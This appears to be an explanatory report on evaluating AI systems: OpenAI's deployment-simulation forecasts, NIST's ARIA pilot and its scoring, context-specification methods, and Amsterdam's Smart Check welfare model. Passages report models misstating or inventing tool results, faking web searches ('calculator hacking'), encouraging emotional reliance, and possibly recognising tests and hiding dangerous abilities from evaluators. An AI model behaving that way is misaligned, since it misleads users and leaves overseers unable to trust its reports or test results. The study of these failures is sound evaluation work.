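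OpenAI has begun to attach such warnings to its own results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on test awareness.

### Tests built from past conversations

Some developers now build tests from the millions of examples of real use they already have. One approach is to collect conversations in which earlier models did badly. These conversations are difficult and realistic, but they cannot show how common a failure is. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on such a collection do not represent average traffic.

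OpenAI's newer method, deployment simulation, instead uses a random sample of conversations with the current model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers remove identifying details and cut each conversation off just after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. These counts serve as a forecast, which the researchers compare with the same counts on real traffic after the release.

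OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes replaying about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series to simulate deployment. Models could hardly tell the replayed conversations from real ones. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. A model that can spot a test when asked does not always think about it unprompted, but the difference between replayed conversations and traditional tests is large.

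The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7, but errors varied widely. The table shows two close forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two poor ones, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of software tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
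| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of three, but that error may matter more to users. Emotional reliance is also among the behaviours in the study closest to the trouble with GPT-4o. A developer that relied on the forecast would have expected emotional reliance to fall slightly, just before it more than doubled.

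Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's collection of difficult conversations. Among behaviours that both could measure and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult conversations in 7 of 13 (54%). This is a clear advantage, but the number of cases is small, and a developer does not know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did not significantly outperform the assumption that the new model would behave like the old one, although the researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better.

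The GPT-5.4 test was also only partly a forecast made in advance. The researchers improved their software and revised the predictions after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

Differences between the test software and the live product caused most of the largest errors, and changes in what people asked mattered less. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

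Replay might have helped with the GPT-4o update, because it can search for new misbehaviour without an existing test for each problem. This search would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that is a single success with a fairly common behaviour. The search might have missed a change of tone that OpenAI's managers had discounted. Because the method produces only one reply per conversation, it cannot show how weeks of agreement affect a person.

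Companies without large stores of conversations can use a model to play the user, as researchers have done with simulated patients. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service case in which a simulator's ranking of versions of an AI agent was closer to the ranking from real conversations than a simpler baseline's was. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that simulated users write longer and more correct messages than real people and are more easily satisfied, so a test that relies on them may overrate a chatbot. They also give praise readily, which makes them a poor check on a model geared toward winning it.

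### Privacy, new uses and live systems

Replay depends on private conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are of little use for predicting how a model will behave when, for example, a lawyer uploads contracts. Outside evaluators usually cannot see such data, so the company that wants to release a model has the best evidence about it.

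As a substitute, the researchers tried WildChat, a public set of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use this as a rough check, but not to confirm a developer's exact figures.

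If a new model can do something that the old one could not, people will also ask for things that no stored conversation contains. The four releases in the study were close relatives, so the good results may not hold for a larger change. Forecasts can lose accuracy even when the model stays the same. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the live product may explain part of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

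OpenAI writes that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it complements red teaming rather than replacing it.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on other systems. A coding agent may edit files, send requests over a network and run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the response to each command. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that date, past examples of responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw pairs of real and simulated transcripts and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had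 none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

That experiment used about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI's employees. OpenAI later applied the approach to GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. Employees of an AI company work on familiar code among colleagues who understand the tool, so these results may transfer poorly to a small business that connects an agent to its bank account.

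### Looking for dangerous abilities

All these methods estimate behaviour in ordinary use. To find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer cannot give it to a small share of the public and count the results, because one success could be a catastrophe. Past conversations are little help either, since few if any would contain a serious attempt. The only acceptable test is in a laboratory, before anyone outside has access, with experts who try to draw the ability out.

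These tests have affected releases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI did so for the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the company's threshold for severe biological harm, but treated the model as if it did.

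This rule suits a test with known weaknesses because the developer can act without proof of danger. However, some of the resulting safeguards may be unnecessary and may obstruct legitimate biologists. The rule also fails if a model recognises the test and hides its ability well enough to appear clearly safe, since the developer would then see no reason for caution. Testers can reduce this risk by making their tests more realistic and by examining the model's reasoning and internal workings, as well as its answers, for signs that it recognised the test.

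## One application tested three ways: the NIST ARIA pilot

OpenAI checked its April 2025 update with fixed prompts, in-house experts and a sample of real users, but each check used a different measure, so the results were hard to compare. NIST has tried to build a common scale through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which puts the same application through fixed prompts, red teaming and a field test. Trained annotators then judge all the conversations by the same criteria. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The red teaming took place in September and October 2024.

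### Three everyday tasks and three kinds of test

The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios, each an everyday task that stands in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Example of a failure | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | It gives away a later plot twist | Easier access to dangerous information, such as on biological materials |
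| Meal Planner | Fit meals to a person's diet, allergies and tastes | It suggests nuts to someone with a nut allergy | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip with correct places, times and costs | It invents a landmark | False statements made with confidence |

NIST uses stand-ins because some risks are too dangerous or too private to test directly. For example, it will not use real personal data, but it can test whether a chatbot withholds facts about fictional characters. For each scenario, NIST set rules, called guardrails, for what an application must share and what it must withhold. An application violates them if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss the series at all would therefore fail.

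The fixed prompts were few and narrow. NIST lists three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. All the meal prompts are about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy or a budget of $50. The travel prompts are about a weekend trip to Baltimore.

Red teamers tried to break the guardrails any way they could think of. Any adult living in the US could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Field testers began with a free conversation on any topic. They then asked about a series, a meal and a trip of their own choosing, for as long as they liked, and filled in a questionnaire after each task. Participants in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, by contrast, worked on set cases with known right answers. ARIA's conversations are closer to ordinary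 use but harder to mark, because the testers choose the details themselves and no answer key can be written in advance.

Every application had to go through all three tests and start each conversation from the same state, which could not change during testing. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) adds that testers use a common interface that hides which application they are talking to. A new model version therefore cannot explain a difference between the tests. But the applications also cannot remember earlier conversations, so the tests miss any harm that builds up over weeks of use.

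### How the scores combine

NIST calls its scoring method the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It arranges the data as a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and one overall score at the top, so that a reader can trace the overall score back to the answers behind it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the arithmetic:

1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.
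2. Average the answers to each question.
3. Average the questions, separately for annotators and for testers.
4. Average the annotators' score and the testers' score to get a score for each test. Fixed prompts have no human tester, so only the annotators count.
5. Take the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

In field testing, the team used the median instead of some of these averages. The published results cover three applications, each on a different task.

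| Application and test | Annotators | Testers | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, fixed prompts | 0.72 | – | 0.72 |
| Travel, red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Travel, field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| TV, fixed prompts | 2.29 | – | 2.29 |
| TV, red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| TV, field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
| Meals, fixed prompts | 6.30 | – | 6.30 |
| Meals, red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
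| Meals, field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The overall scores are therefore 2.88 for the travel application, 4.29 for the TV application and 6.30 for the meal planner. Each kind of test produced the highest score for one application, so a developer who ran only one kind would have missed the worst result for the other two.

Taking the highest score is a cautious choice, because a good result in one test cannot cancel a bad one in another. But the other two tests then have no effect on the result. The meal planner's field testing score could fall to zero or double, and its overall score would still be 6.30. A plain average of the three tests would have given it 4.16. The rule also favours noisy tests, because chance can push a score based on very little data far up or down, and only the upward errors reach the top of the tree.

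Using the median also affects the overall score. Only five items from the field testers' questionnaire counted towards CoRIx, and for the TV application these scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, giving a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field testing score would have been 3.46, slightly below red teaming, and the overall score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.55. Either method is defensible, but a reader who saw only the overall score would not know that it depended on this choice.

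### Why the tests disagreed

The meal planner looked much riskier in tests with fixed prompts than in tests with people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may poorly represent how people plan meals.

Users' inattention cannot explain why field testing turned up fewer problems, because annotators who read the same conversations also found far fewer than with fixed prompts. On the question about basic functionality, they gave the meal planner 9.00 with fixed prompts and 1.88 in field testing. The prompts are a more likely cause. Several read like replies in the middle of a conversation, such as "Actually, this is what I meant", and would make little sense if the software sent each one on its own. One prompt asks for the meat to be as raw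 as possible. Field testers could also rephrase a question after a confused answer, which a fixed script does not allow.

The TV application shows the opposite pattern. Its field testers gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which produced the three scores of 5.00. They typically disagreed strongly that the application had revealed spoilers, which scores 0, the best possible result. In the pilot, CoRIx measures "validity and reliability", a category broad enough to include unhelpful answers. The TV application's overall risk score therefore largely reflects the middling ratings rather than any failure to withhold spoilers.

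Annotators were less reassured about the guardrails than users were, scoring the TV application 3.26 for guardrail violations in the same field tests. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, while the questionnaire asked only about spoilers. But a viewer who has not reached season five may also fail to recognise a detail from it. Similarly, users may not discover that a landmark is invented until they arrive. This gap between what people see and what they notice, which the evaluation plan lists as something to measure, is a good reason to collect both kinds of judgement, but averaging them into one score partly hides it.

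Annotators also answered different questions for different tests. Five questions covered every kind of conversation, but others, such as whether a reply contained superfluous information, covered only conversations with people. On the five shared questions alone, the TV application averages 2.29 with fixed prompts, 3.74 in red teaming and 2.88 in field testing, so red teaming becomes its worst test. The meal planner's averages barely change when the other questions are excluded, at 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84, so only the TV application's pattern across the tests depends on which questions NIST included.

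### Seven annotators and 1,582 annotations

The common scale required a lot of manual work. Seven annotators, who first had to train on the scenarios and pass a quality test, made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. Schwartz and colleagues also specify in the design document that several annotators work on each conversation without being told which kind of test it came from, and that they must not guess at a user's intentions. The annotators could probably often guess the kind of test anyway, because a red teamer's attack is easy to spot.

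The central question, whether the application had violated a guardrail, went unanswered in about a third of the attempts, even though the annotators had written criteria to follow and the subjects were only television, food and travel. Of 964 attempts, annotators answered yes for 185 and no for 445. They could not tell in 111 cases, and the other 223 had no verdict because of the answer to an earlier question.

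NIST also reports a calibrated set of judgements, with 49 violations, 218 cases without one, and no undecided cases. Calibration usually means that annotators compare their decisions and agree on how to read the rules. Violations made up 29% of definite answers before calibration and 18% after it. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may not be the only reason for the fall. But if reading the rules differently can change the violation rate by roughly a third, differences of a few tenths of a point between CoRIx scores mean little.

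Some questions may not have measured the applications at all. On the question about superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three different chatbots doing three different tasks are unlikely to score so similarly. Annotators made only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, so the scores may reflect the annotators' habits or the way the team processed sparse data. The question still counted towards the result, and it raised every field testing score.

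### Stand-in risks and small samples

Schwartz and colleagues defend stand-in tasks by pointing to NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, which began in 1996. The evaluations use general telephone conversations to measure a skill that banks and call centres need. The argument works well for speaker recognition because telling two voices apart takes much the same skill in a test as in a bank.

The TV spoiler task is a weaker proxy for protecting dangerous information. A developer can train a model to refuse requests about biological weapons and add filters for that subject. In the TV scenario, the user tells the application which episodes to keep secret, so the test measures how well it follows a new instruction. An application could be good at one and bad at the other. Leaking one spoiler in a hundred conversations is also only a nuisance, while leaking instructions for making a weapon at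 the same rate would be intolerable. NIST says it will examine in each round of ARIA how well the tasks represent the underlying risks, so a low score on spoilers is not yet evidence of safety with dangerous information. The meal planner task is closer to a real hazard, since a recipe with nuts can directly hurt someone with an allergy.

The pilot's samples were small. Greenberg and colleagues report that the score trees drew on 196 annotated conversations from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, although 457 people had enrolled. If four of 19 testers encountered a problem, the true rate among users could plausibly be from about 9% to 43%. The pilot's scores do not include such ranges, but NIST plans to add them. NIST also warns that the three applications cannot be meaningfully compared because each did a different task. The meal planner's score of 6.30 therefore does not show that it is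 riskier than the TV application, which scored 4.29.

NIST also waited until after the tests to decide which questions would count as evidence of validity. In future rounds, it intends to decide this while designing the questions. A complaint about dull conversation can currently count as much as a broken guardrail, but NIST may give some questions more weight in future rounds.

The field test recorded how likely testers said they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip, but not whether they did so or what happened as a result. Testers also knew that they were taking part in a study. ARIA captured more of real use than a benchmark would, since people chose their own questions and reacted to the answers, but it included none of the workplaces, deadlines and colleagues that surround a deployed system.

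The red-teaming results were also about a year old when the report appeared, and a developer could have replaced the underlying model several times in that period. The delay matters less than it would for a safety certificate, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the tests for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. Judging by the pilot, this also applies to the number at the top of a CoRIx tree, and the branches below it are more informative.

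### Deciding what to measure in a particular setting

NIST has since turned to helping other organisations run their own evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft that was open for comment until October, offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims. In September 2026 NIST also published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

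Such an organisation has to decide what to test for, which NIST did itself in the pilot. Reva Schwartz, who led the writing of ARIA's two design documents, has since left NIST and worked with others on methods for making this decision. Their papers illustrate the methods with invented cases and report no evaluation of a system in use.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn people's concerns about an AI system into defined properties that an evaluator can measure. Evaluators first collect concerns through interviews, workshops and documents. They group the concerns, then name and define each group. Next, they work out how the system might cause each effect and what someone would have to observe to detect it. They record the results in a "context brief", along with what is still unknown.

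In the example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants to use AI to screen applicants for the job of rail operations controller. The tool ranks the applicants, and a chatbot answers recruiters' questions about them. Four concerns about the tool become things to measure: whether it saves staff time or creates rework (productivity), whether employees will rely on it until they lose their own skills (over-reliance), whether it shifts liability to frontline workers (accountability), and who benefits and who bears new risks (fairness).

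The brief suggests that over-reliance may occur because recruiters with many applications and little time simply accept the top of the list. It lists the evidence an evaluator would need, including how often recruiters overrule the ranking, whether anyone records these decisions, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application. A benchmark could not provide this evidence, because recruiters' behaviour depends on their workload.

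The definition cannot yet support a decision, because the rate at which recruiters overrule the tool means little without a separate check on the quality of its recommendations. Suppose recruiters accept 95 of 100 recommendations. If the five they reject are the only poor ones, they are using good judgement, but if 20 were poor, they accepted at least 15 poor ones.

The example also shows that the process can easily leave out the people with the most at stake. Holmes and colleagues name job applicants among the affected groups, but the interviews in the example are with recruitment staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief lists no applicants among its stakeholders. Applicants might well have raised a concern that none of the four properties fully covers, such as whether anyone would explain a rejection. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack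 the skills to run the process, that their documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that internal politics can limit what people are willing to say.

### From a context brief to a shared testing service

Context specification is the first stage of CIRCLE, a procedure named after the initials of its six stages. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) presented it at a conference in 2026. Their paper uses the example of an imaginary school district that is worried about teachers and students relying too heavily on a chatbot.

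| Stage | Document it produces | In the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context brief | Teachers, school leaders and the community name over-reliance as a concern |
| Identify | Evaluation design plan | Evaluators define its signs, such as teachers checking content less often |
| Represent | Evaluation execution plan | Teachers with varied experience try the chatbot in realistic conditions |
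| Compare | Findings synthesis report | Evaluators examine how often teachers review quizzes written by AI, and how students score |
| Learn | Stakeholder insights brief | Schools discuss the findings and decide what to change |
| Extend | Continuous monitoring plan | The district and its schools watch for changes in use and learning |

CIRCLE fixes one of the pilot's weaknesses by having evaluators define the property before they write the questions. Findings from the last stage also feed back into the first, so the definition can change when teachers find new uses for the chatbot. But completing six stages, each with its own document, is a lot of work for a school. Schwartz and colleagues accept that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

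The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is meant to spread that cost by having sponsors pay for large shared trials instead of each building their own. Schwartz and Waters describe a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems, while software ran scripted conversations on the same tasks. Evaluators would sort both sets of results with the same scoring guide, once with human judgement and once with a language model. A "metrics hub" would publish regular figures, such as how often people abandon a tool or have to correct its work. FRAME was still developing both the sandbox and the hub when they wrote.

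The design keeps ARIA's best feature, the comparison of scripts and people on the same task, and would fix its shortage of testers. Unlike ARIA's testers, FRAME's participants would annotate their own conversations, which saves labour and captures things a transcript cannot, such as why someone gave up. But participants may miss problems, since the ARIA pilot's field testers reported no spoilers in conversations where annotators found guardrail violations. An outside check on a sample of the self-reports would show how much users miss.

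FRAME would share another limit with ARIA, because participants doing a study task at home are under none of the pressure that the rail operator's recruiters face. Holmes and colleagues say that where a risk arises from workload, evaluators may have to observe the work itself. A sandbox could show that people find a ranking persuasive, but the operator would still need a pilot in its own recruitment office to learn how recruiters respond to one on a busy day.

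### Turning use cases into test scenarios

ARIA's scenarios covered three tasks that almost anyone might do, but a bank or a hospital needs many more scenarios, and more specific ones. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene et al., 2026), a project of NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, tried out a way to produce such scenarios for the US financial sector.

The researchers began with a one-page worksheet for recording the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. For a loan system, a loan officer is a direct user and an applicant an indirect one, so the worksheet also covers people who never operate the system. Seventeen experts from the sector, including some from its largest institutions, discussed their most important uses of AI in meetings of about an hour. The researchers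 identified six: defending against cyberattacks, helping programmers, gathering evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded the six use cases into 107 scenarios for red teaming. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a short story about the system in use, with an objective for the red team. The team reviewed the output of each step before the model began the next, to keep it from basing stories on unrealistic titles. Two researchers checked all the scenarios.

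This is the most fully tested of the four methods, since real experts supplied the use cases and the researchers ran the whole procedure. They have not yet used the scenarios to test an AI system. They have written a scoring guide for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but have not formally tested it with experts.

The selection also has a gap, because every use case the experts offered was internal to the bank, even though they stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reluctant to discuss systems that deal with customers, or that banks avoid such systems because of the risk. Either way, the 107 scenarios give the least coverage to customer-facing systems, which worried the experts most. Using a language model to expand the scenarios may narrow the range further, because language models tend to write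 plausible, typical stories, and serious failures often begin with something unusual. Records of past incidents and complaints would be a useful second source.

Even a realistic scenario may not have an outcome that evaluators can measure. A bank that files a report of suspicious activity rarely learns whether the report helped the police, so an evaluator can check whether an AI-written report is clear and complete, but not whether it was worth filing. Choong and colleagues see the same problem in hospitals and schools, where the results that matter may take years to appear and have many causes besides the AI system.

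## A welfare screening model in a live pilot: Amsterdam's Smart Check

A city that investigates a welfare application usually finds out whether anything was wrong with it, whereas a bank may never learn whether its report of suspicious activity was useful. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at the applicant's home. An investigation can also delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

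In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find real errors in a higher share of them, and screen with less bias than caseworkers did. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of the debt that comes from having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

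In 2021, the Dutch national government resigned over a scandal in which it had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Amsterdam therefore tested Smart Check cautiously, first on past investigations, then on recent applications with no consequences for the applicants, and finally in a live pilot.

### Training on past investigations

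Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including whether a person had applied for benefits before, their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which data led to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent for further investigation.

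Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's help. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. First, city staff had decided which past cases were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn the same bias. Second, the data came from people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process.

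The same labels affect every result that follows. A flag counts as "wrong" when a member of staff disagreed with it, so the tests compare the model with human judgement rather than with the truth about each applicant.

### Four measures of fairness

The city had to decide what would count as bias. Openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) describes the city's procedure, in which the team uses a decision tree to choose a suitable measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show that this choice mattered.

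| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

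The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on three of these measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate because its flags against them were more often wrong.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials saw investigation without cause as the main harm and wanted each group to bear an equal part of it. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mostly measured the model's efficiency.

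The city could not have equalized all four measures. For example, two groups of 1,000 people each might have 600 and 400 applications worth investigating. A model that catches 70% of these in both groups and wrongly flags 30% of the remaining people has equal false positive rates. It makes 420 correct flags and 120 wrong ones in the first group, and 280 correct and 180 wrong in the second. The other three measures differ. The model flags 54% of the first group and 46% of the second, 22% of its flags are wrong in the first and 39% in the second, and the false positive share is 12% of the first group and 18% of the second.

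The conflict follows from how the measures are defined:

false positive rate = detection rate × base rate / (1 − base rate) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)

If two groups have the same detection rate and the same false discovery rate (above zero) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people in that data. These rates are based on labels assigned by staff, so they may reflect staff bias.

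A more accurate model can narrow several of these gaps at once, but no model that wrongly flags people can close all of them while the base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

### A trial without consequences

In the second stage, the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no effect on the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The table compares these results with those of the later stages. There, "more often" means "wrongly flagged more often".

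| Who or what did the screening | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch people more often | Women more often |
| Original model, trial | Non-Dutch people 30% more often, and non-Western nationals nearly twice as often as Western ones | Men 14% more often |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost equal | No correction attempted |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch people more often | Women 22% more often |

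The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, even though it had no access to nationality. Some of its 15 inputs presumably differ between people with and without a migration background, so the model could pick up the difference from those inputs.

The team corrected this by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each case counts. Among cases worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and most of the bias by nationality disappeared.

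The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened this gap. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

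Internal tests also suggested that Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. With these results, the city went ahead.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms, gives the dates as April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

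According to the register, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and a third employee decided on the benefit. Staff were also trained and instructed not to trust the model too much. The first officer therefore probably dismissed some wrong flags before an investigation began.

The model nevertheless failed to meet its aims. Investigations increased, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. The nationality bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man.

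A flaw in the pilot's design makes these results harder to interpret. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. An officer who checks a flagged application already knows that the model flagged it, so these checks can't substitute for independent screening. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications without the model, the city would have had a fair comparison from the same months and the same kind of applicants.

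### Why so many flags were wrong

The model was trained on data in which about half the cases were worth investigating, then applied to a population in which far fewer were. This distribution shift in the base rate can make a screening model useless even if its error rates stay the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model catches 70% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the others. The share of its flags that are correct is:

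0.7 × base rate / (0.7 × base rate + 0.3 × (1 − base rate))

Among 1,000 cases with a base rate of 50%, the model makes 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so 70% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 applicants with a base rate of 7%, it makes 49 correct flags and 279 wrong ones, so only 15% are correct. It flags 328 of these applicants, while caseworkers would have flagged about 70.

The 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged. Nobody knows what share actually had something wrong, because caseworkers miss some problems and suspect some people without cause. It could be lower than 7%, since more than half of investigations find nothing. In 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Fraud is a narrower category than error, but if only 3% of applications had something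 wrong, just 7% of the imaginary model's flags would be correct.

The mismatch also changes what a score means. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem in the training data, where half the applications had problems, the odds were 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. With a base rate of 7%, those odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096, which is a chance of roughly 9%. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to have a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. These figures are rough because they assume that problem applications look the same in both populations, which is unlikely to be quite true.

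Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, because wrong flags far outnumbered missed cases in the pilot, and considers this easy to fix. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations but more missed applications with problems. However, the earlier trial also used recent applications, so a threshold that was too low should have caused trouble there too. The threshold is probably only part of the explanation, and Lighthouse Reports says the cause of the model's decline is difficult to determine.

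### The reversed bias

Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected. The applicants may also have changed, since the pilot began more than a year after the last application in the trial. Different officers may have judged the flagged files by different standards, which would change the number of wrong flags even if the model behaved as before. The pilot's bias against women and Dutch nationals matches the one the city had earlier found among its caseworkers, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell whether this is a coincidence.

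Chance could also account for some of the gap. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged one person in ten. A gap of 22% would then mean 88 women and 72 men, and if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged one person in five, the gap would be 176 to 144, and chance would produce one at least that large only about one time in 20. A longer pilot would have settled this, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

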